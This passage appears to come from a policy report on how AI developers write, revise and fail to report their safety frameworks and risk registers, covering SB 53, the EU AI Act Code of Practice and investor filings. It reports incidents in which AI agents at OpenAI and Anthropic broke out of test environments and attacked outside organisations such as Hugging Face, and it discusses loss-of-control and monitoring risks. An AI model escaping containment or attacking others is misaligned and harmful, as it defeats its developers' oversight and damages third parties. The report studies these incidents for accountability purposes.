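OpenAI has already handled another incident, known as "RubyGems", differently. It filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this, but said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv treated the missing report as a breach of EU rules in its headline, but acknowledged in the article that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter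 #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Bargaining, oversight or advantage

Bargaining over SB 53 best explains why the California law didn't require a report. While industry groups were opposing the bill, legislators made injury a condition for reporting a loss of control. The earlier wording might well have covered the attack. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, but there is no public evidence that it asked for this change.

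The law's focus on release has a different origin. The July draft already tied the public report on each model to deployment, and the Legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts". Even legislators who wanted a stronger law seem to have thought most of the danger begins at release.

OpenAI may have made the same mistake in its own framework. Its chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model's capabilities, and the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta suggest that other developers also trusted their test environments too much. But OpenAI was free to cover more than the law required, and it had a financial reason not to. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying that its new security standards for training and testing brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A firm commitment to contain models during tests would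 have brought some of that cost and delay earlier.

OpenAI's openness after the attack is only modest evidence of good faith. The company identified its own models as the attackers and let outside researchers investigate. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure, so continued silence would have been risky.

The omission in the second register is harder to explain as an oversight because of its timing. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, the same month in which it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity by its agents. If the people who limited the framework's coverage of internal use knew about that activity, the omission looks much more like a choice. If they didn't, it probably happened because OpenAI's testers and policy staff weren't sharing information.

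The outside investigation couldn't settle this. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the incident. OpenAI also limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out May. California's lawsuit could produce better evidence, because the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal documents from May.

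## Risks and promises removed or left unreported after publication

After publishing its register, a developer can also delete a risk, weaken the promise attached to it, or leave the text unchanged and never report the results it promised. Edits are easier to catch than missing reports, because old versions usually survive and anyone can compare them with the new ones.

### What OpenAI removed in April 2025

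OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main risks in the first edition of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023. It removed persuasion in the edition of 15 April 2025, saying that its rules for model behaviour and its other policies would cover it. This does not explain why a bad test result for persuasion should no longer hold up a release, as it can for a tracked risk.

OpenAI's 2025 edition also dropped a commitment to look for new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues note that the beta had promised a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk", and had called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive". Researchers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looked for such work and found adversarial testing and bug bounties, which mostly reveal weaknesses in OpenAI's existing systems.

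Dropping the search for new risks may matter more than dropping persuasion. Persuasion is one risk, and the Frontier Governance Framework partly restored it thirteen months later. Without the search, OpenAI is more likely to miss the next risk, and the Preparedness Framework no longer commits it to looking.

### How xAI and Google DeepMind reworded their promises

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. The researchers could therefore compare the old and new texts against the same criteria, and they lowered both companies' scores on several of them. xAI replaced its February 2025 text in August of that year, and Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 in September. A "safety case" in the table is a structured argument that a model is safe enough.

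| Company | Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to testing by external experts | No commitment to testing, though xAI "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Contacting law enforcement | xAI would do so "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Revising a safety case after release | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
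| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Who reviews the decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Comparison with competitors | No provision | The company may use it to justify releasing a model |

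Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public text, or may have learned that its first promises were badly calibrated. But it's hard to see what xAI could have learned that would justify replacing "immediately" with "may". Google DeepMind has a better excuse for dropping its example of doubled progress, since such a rate is difficult to measure, but it didn't replace the example with anything easier to measure.

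xAI did keep some numerical thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, the August text still covers malicious uses that pose a non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also sets numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. But the Institute found no procedure that connects a breach of these limits to a decision about release. A reader who only checked whether the numbers had survived would miss that xAI needn't do anything when a model exceeds them.

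Google DeepMind also added a risk domain, harmful manipulation, in version 3.0. The company still calls the domain exploratory and recommends the lowest of its three security levels for it. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind lengthened its list while weakening several of the promises attached to it, so a count of risk domains would show only the improvement.

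### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most important of these changes on 24 February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause training in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. These levels required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic kept the commitment through version 2.2.

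In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay its own work only in certain circumstances, and only for models it calls highly capable. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

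| Situation when safeguards aren't ready | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0, for a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Pause | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
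| A close competitor has weak protections | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last situation is probably the most likely, given how many companies are competing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under the old policy, it applied the stronger safeguards when it was unsure about a model's capabilities. Uncertainty about competitors now reduces its obligations instead, because neither promise to delay applies without good evidence about them.

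Anthropic's old promise was less absolute than its reputation suggested. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said that if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, points out that earlier versions openly reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Its author concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

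Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic adds that some of the planned safeguards may be impossible for one company, citing a RAND study which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

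This is a serious argument, but it covers only the direct effect of a pause. Anthropic also says its original policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons misuse and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If one company's promise can raise standards at others, withdrawing it can lower them. An expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had already "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

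Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to disclose more, in effect replacing a promise to stop with several promises to explain its decisions to go ahead. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that includes an explanation of how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the report.

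On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic openly connects the rewrite to the approaching thresholds, saying it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting to cross the threshold.

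Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The contrast is fair, although Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 never uses the word "pause", and readers have to open the policy to learn what the company no longer promises. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, but its list of versions doesn't include one for version 3.0. The entry in the policy's change log is two sentences and a link to the announcement.

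In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It always had that freedom, as does any other developer.

### Retreat at other companies

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent companies a survey, which all four answered. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. Each expert could decide how much weight to give the evidence.

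The finding is therefore expert judgement, not a line-by-line comparison of texts. The Institute attributes the criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to one reviewer, and some are stronger than others. The reviewer's criticism of OpenAI concerned the clause on competitors' releases. This clause weakens the pledge but doesn't void it, because OpenAI still requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, and it delayed training in August 2026.

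The criticisms of Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to reconcile with METR's December 2025 review, which counted both companies' frameworks among eight that set conditions for halting development. Both companies published new versions in April 2026, so the retreat may have come after the review. METR also checked only whether such conditions existed, and a company can keep a condition while making it much easier to avoid.

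The companies still talk about pauses. The Institute notes that in 2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to pause. Both said a pause would depend on well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

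### What companies reported on their White House commitments

A company can also leave a published promise unchanged but never show that it kept it. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The government set up no system to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

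In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched the companies' own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

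The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies were much readier to publish some kinds of information than others.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
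|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Reports uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Tests for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities. Even OpenAI, which scored highest, got no credit for reporting its model's limitations.

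Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven got zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each got at most two of the three available points, so the average can't exceed 21%. The next lowest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. That result is more surprising, because a company that wants people to use its reward scheme has little reason to keep it secret.

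A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The security commitment also made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. Some high scores, however, are generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that didn't make image or audio models automatically got full marks. Meta earned a child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

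The first seven companies' commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most powerful model. A company could release a model just below its threshold and publish nothing about it without breaking the commitments.

### Missing frameworks and system cards

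The promise companies made at Seoul is easier to check because it required them to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, but in December METR still counted eight signatories without one, two more than Stelling and colleagues counted.

In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that at least two of the late signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no public framework. It gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies it graded. It didn't grade the other late signatories, so their current position is less certain. Publishing nothing gives Mistral an odd advantage, because it has no text that anyone could accuse it of weakening, whereas Anthropic's rewrite led to headlines about a broken promise.

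A similar problem arises when a developer releases a model without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish its system card until 20 August, the same day as the company's revised framework. For about six weeks, the public could use the model but couldn't read the results of xAI's safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

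Whether a missing system card breaks a promise depends on how the promise was worded. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results for "major deployments", which lets it decide what counts as major. Google DeepMind's framework lists the capabilities the company tracks but doesn't commit it to publishing system cards. xAI wasn't among the companies that made the White House commitments.

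OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 is defensible if the model added nothing dangerous to what was already available, but readers would expect to find the evidence for that in the card. A late card is less harmful than a missing one, but it arrives after customers have chosen the model and journalists have reviewed it. SB 53 now requires a transparency report at release, so a gap like the one for Grok 4 could lead to a fine in California.

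### Telling learning from retreat

Companies defend their revisions by saying that a framework has to change as knowledge grows. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and the history supports the need for revision. When the company wrote the first version, its models were essentially chat programs, and now they write and run code and operate computers. The thresholds were also much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

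Developers are right to change a policy when they learn from using it, but the lessons they cite can be convenient as well as true. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and admitted several lapses. In two cases it relaxed the rule it had just failed to meet and gave a plausible reason for doing so. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, so it extended the interval to six months because it thought rushed tests were poor tests. It had also failed to design the tests in one domain to show a required safety margin, and it replaced that requirement with a looser one because it didn't think anyone could yet estimate the margin reliably.

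Outsiders can assess this only because Anthropic published the lapses together with the changes. They also need to know what evidence prompted a change and when the company obtained it. The most useful disclosure would be a list of existing or planned models that would have met the old condition but don't meet the new one. If there are none, the company gained little from the change and probably made it for the reason it gave. That reason needs much stronger support if the company's next product is on the list.

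Anthropic's revision of 14 May 2025 shows how much difference that statement would make. Later that month, the company applied its third level of security for the first time. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers this level must withstand, whereas the previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic said that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a few employees able to steal the model hardly affected that danger. That may well be correct, but the company's change log doesn't record whether its security would have met the standard in force on 13 May.

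## What the EU AI Act prescribes and what it leaves to the provider

A developer that publishes a framework voluntarily can change its list of risks whenever it likes. The EU AI Act removes part of that freedom for two groups of providers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess four named risks if they sign the Code of Practice, but they decide what else belongs on the list. Providers of AI systems with sensitive uses, such as recruitment, must look for a much wider range of harms, although they can sometimes conclude that the rules don't apply to their system.

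### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether it is.

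The Act defines systemic risk but does not list the risks. A systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The Code turns this definition into a partial list. Under its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories must always assess these four risks:

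- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation.

For each risk, a signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release. The signatory can use methods below the state of the art only if they are enough to rule out the risk conclusively.

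AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that signatories must consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) as well as its capabilities. This fills a gap in frameworks that rely on capability thresholds, because a model with modest capabilities can still do serious damage if it tends to act recklessly and has access to sensitive systems.

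### How signatories look for other risks

The four fixed risks are a minimum. Samwald and colleagues also set out a process for finding others:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It has to take account of past incidents, near misses, similar models and information from the AI Office.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
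3. It decides which of them are systemic risks that its model actually poses.

Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained nothing like the first step. An appendix to the Code also gives examples of what might go on the list, including the three domains that none of the leading companies' frameworks covered: non-discrimination, public mental health and concentration of power. A signatory that follows the process honestly therefore can't overlook them.

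A provider can still drop these risks at the third step, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. This requirement works much like OpenAI's "net new" test. A provider can argue that discrimination isn't specific to advanced models because small, old ones discriminate too. It could say the same of emotional dependence, since people became attached to much simpler chatbots. The argument is weaker for concentration of power, which probably depends on very capable AI, but the provider can say that this danger is still too distant to come from its current model.

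The Code's introductory principles discourage easy exclusions. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment, and they agree to interpret the appendix in good faith. Cohere's reason for leaving out autonomy, that the studies were immature, would be hard to reconcile with these principles. But the principles only guide interpretation, and the step-by-step process doesn't itself require signatories to give a reason for each risk they consider and then drop.

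### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and do the same for every update. The framework must contain several things that published registers usually lack:

- a justification of the criteria by which the company decides that a risk is acceptable
- an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far
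- an account of whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead
- a log of how and why the framework has changed.

The forecast could be particularly useful because a company that has told the AI Office it expects to reach the next tier within six months can't easily claim later that the capability took it by surprise. Under the change log requirement, xAI and Google DeepMind would also have had to explain edits like those of 2025, at least to the regulator. Each signatory must also review at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework and record any instances where it hasn't.

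The company must say who is responsible for each part of this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A listed risk should therefore have an owner inside the company, but an unlisted risk may not.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model before release. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says the report must detail how the signatory identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

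This makes it hard for outsiders to judge some omissions. For example, OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework has no capability tiers for harmful manipulation, and readers of the public version cannot find out whether the company gave the AI Office a fuller justification. Even the regulator depends heavily on what the company considers worth telling it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Code requires disclosure at many stages but lets providers define what is relevant. She has proposed a public taxonomy of such choices.

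### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The Code could have included discrimination as a fifth fixed risk. Its first draft, from November 2024, had a section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks", as the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows. The taxonomy included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research.

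By March 2025 both had been dropped from the mandatory list. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to a second list, of risks that signatories would only have to consider as possible additions. It also left out performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. METR based its sample *Safety and Security Framework* for developers mainly on this draft, and the sample names the same four risks as the final Code.

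Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief. They said the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, contrary to what legislators had agreed. Companies pushed for a less demanding Code, though their complaints were mostly broader. Meta, for instance, said the Code went beyond the Act.

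The critics had a good legal point, because the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights. The Commission also used them as an example in its July 2025 press release on the final Code, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. As a compromise, the final text now requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they compile their lists, but not to conclude that any of these risks is systemic.

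There was still a practical reason to separate discrimination from the other four. Discrimination usually arises when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, and the Act has other rules for such uses, though they don't apply yet.

### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, citing legal uncertainty. No large Chinese developer signed. These positions are as of August 2025, when the European Commission (2025) warned that new signatories might not appear on its list immediately.

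xAI's partial signature makes no difference to the four fixed risks, since the chapter it signed is the one that contains them. Meta's refusal matters more. Its 2025 framework covered neither loss of control nor manipulation, and signing would have obliged it to assess both. That doesn't show why Meta refused, because the Code contains many other duties that it might have wanted to avoid.

Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, but it is still bound by Article 55. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance by other appropriate methods. However, a provider that doesn't sign can dispute whether manipulation is a systemic risk, while a signatory has already agreed to assess it.

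The EU has since given up one way of closing this gap. The original Act let the Commission formally approve the Code and give it general validity across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law adopted in July 2026, removed that power. According to the regulation, codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act. Signing the Code therefore doesn't guarantee that a provider will avoid a fine.

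### How a provider can declare its own system low-risk

The Act also covers AI systems, meaning finished tools rather than the models inside them. An annex lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, and the Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights.

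This duty is far broader than any that a frontier framework imposes. It has no minimum of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it covers a tool that unfairly rejects a single applicant. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. If hundreds of employers use the same tool and it rejects the same applicants every time, the provider could argue that this harm comes from the tool's popularity, which no design change would fix, and leave it out.

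Article 6(3) allows a much larger omission. A provider can conclude that its system isn't high-risk, even though the annex lists its use, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out four conditions. A system is exempt if it meets any one of them, but never if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work.

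The table shows how this might work for a recruitment tool, depending on what the tool does.

| What the tool does | Condition the provider could cite | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Converts all CVs to the same layout | It performs a narrow procedural task | Not high-risk |
| Corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished interview notes | It improves work that a person has already completed | Not high-risk |
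| Flags past hiring decisions that depart from the firm's usual pattern, for a person to review | It detects deviations without replacing human judgement | Not high-risk, unless it evaluates individuals |
| Summarises each CV for the recruiter | It performs a preparatory task | Open to dispute |
| Ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job | None, because it profiles people | High-risk |

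The summarising tool's provider can say that the recruiter still makes every decision and can open the full CV at any time. But a recruiter with 500 applications may read only the summaries. If the tool tends to leave out foreign qualifications, it will influence who gets an interview without the applicants knowing. A regulator might also decide that a summary of someone's strengths and weaknesses is an evaluation, and therefore profiling.

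The provider first decides whether its tool is high-risk. If it concludes that the tool isn't, Article 9 doesn't apply, and the Act doesn't require the provider to look for discrimination or any other harm. That conclusion removes the whole register, whereas an exclusion in a frontier framework usually removes one risk.

As a partial safeguard, Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. Authorities can also re-examine a system they suspect is high-risk. *Database registration*, an unofficial guide to the Act, puts the maximum fine for deliberate misclassification at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But almost any provider of a tool like the one that summarises CVs could plausibly argue that its mistake was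 honest.

### What the 2026 amending law changed

The database was supposed to let outsiders see which providers had exempted themselves, and why. In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending this kind of registration in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package intended to reduce the burden on companies. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, warning that providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption when they didn't qualify.

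In the amending law, legislators kept the registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two of the items that a provider had to enter. These were the list of member states where the system is available and a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk.

The provider of the summarising tool would still have to register the tool's purpose and the condition it relied on. Someone searching the database would see that the company regards the tool as preparatory, but not why it thinks a summary won't influence the outcome. The deletion saves the provider very little work, because it has to write a full assessment anyway. But the deletion removes the only part of the reasoning that a rejected applicant or a journalist could have checked without a regulator's help.

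The amending law also postponed the high-risk rules. For recruitment tools and the annex's other listed uses, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The law's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. This is a fair reason, because providers can't easily comply without the standards.

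Article 6 is among the postponed provisions, so until December 2027 a provider doesn't have to document why it considers its system exempt. Systems already on the market by then will remain outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company with a doubtful recruitment tool therefore has a reason to launch it early and change it as little as possible.

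### Which omissions the Act prevents

The two routes together leave different gaps for different risks.

| Risk | What a signatory of the Code must do | What else the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Assess it for every covered model | Little that is specific to the risk |
| Manipulation | Assess it for every covered model | A ban on some harmful manipulation |
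| Discrimination | Consider it, and assess it only if it seems systemic | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment, from December 2027 |
| Harm to mental health | Consider it, and assess it only if it seems systemic | A ban on harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities |
| Sexualised images of real people | Consider it, and assess it only if it seems systemic | A ban since 2 December 2026 |
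| Concentration of power | Consider it, and assess it only if it seems systemic | Nothing specific |

The Act is most effective against the simplest kind of omission, in which a signatory doesn't mention one of the four fixed risks. It also changes the incentives. Under SB 53 a developer mostly risks a fine for breaking its own promises, whereas under Article 55 failing to assess a systemic risk is itself a violation, with a maximum fine of 3% of annual sales. In the earlier invented example, listing a risk cost the company $20.05 million and omitting it cost $10 million. With $20 billion in sales, the company would face a maximum fine of $600 million, and a 1.7% chance of paying it would make listing the risk cheaper.

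That calculation holds only if the regulator can show that the missing risk was systemic. With a signatory, it hardly needs to argue this for the four fixed risks. For discrimination or emotional dependence, it would first have to establish that the risk meets the definition, so the chance of a fine may be close to zero.

The Act's bans apply whether or not a provider's framework mentions the risk. For example, the amended Act prohibits a provider from marketing a system without adequate safeguards if the system foreseeably generates sexualised images like those Grok produced.

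The Act does much less about risks that a company lists but then plays down. Signatories to the Code set their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's review. OpenAI's promise to keep risks within "acceptable levels" probably comes from the Code, which also leaves "acceptable" undefined.

Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, and privacy law restricts its use. The amending law now allows model providers to process such data where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so a developer will find it harder to claim that discrimination is impossible to measure legally. But under the same law, this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

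### Enforcement since August 2026

Martino Lena notes that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also fine a provider that answers its questions with incomplete or misleading information, even where giving the same information to the public might not be punishable.

Officials soon made clear that they might use these powers after the summer's break-ins by AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*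 (2026), which relays a Euronews story, says that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic because the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

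These questions follow the Code closely. Signatories have to reassess their frameworks if an incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks aren't acceptable, or if their safeguards have become materially less effective. A company that left its risk assessment unchanged after its agents broke into other organisations would have to explain why. The Commission hasn't published the answers, which could reveal omissions that no public document shows. An open letter to EU leaders has already criticised the Commission for relying too much on what providers declare about themselves.

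The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. On that theory, the Commission would have to show that the companies should have foreseen that a model might escape during a test and that they failed to assess the danger properly, but not that they owed it an incident report. Article 55 gives the theory some support because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If the Commission succeeds,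 a developer will no longer be able to omit such a risk from its assessment on the grounds that the model was still in testing.

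## What company filings to investors leave out about AI

A developer that sells shares to the public must also write a risk register for investors. Misleading them can cost it far more than SB 53's fines, so omissions should be rarer. But securities law requires it to disclose only risks to the company, and it can describe those at length while disclosing little about harm to anyone else.

### What counts as a risk to investors

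Companies listed in the United States file an annual report (10-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2005 the SEC has required most of them to include a section on risk factors, the things that could make an investment in the company lose value. As Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a false or incomplete 10-K can lead to SEC penalties, lawsuits and criminal charges. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2024 financial year and obtained $8.2 billion.

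A company should list a risk in its filing if the risk is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose a chatbot damages its users' mental health and costs them $5 billion in treatment and lost earnings. The developer should probably list the risk if it expects lawsuits or a loss of customers, but it can argue that the $5 billion is immaterial if it expects to lose no money from the harm.

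Listing a risk in an investor filing commits a company to much less than listing it in a safety framework, because a risk factor doesn't oblige the company to test or delay anything. Listing the risk may even help in court, where the company can argue that it warned investors. A company therefore has reason to list almost every risk, in words general enough to cover whatever happens.

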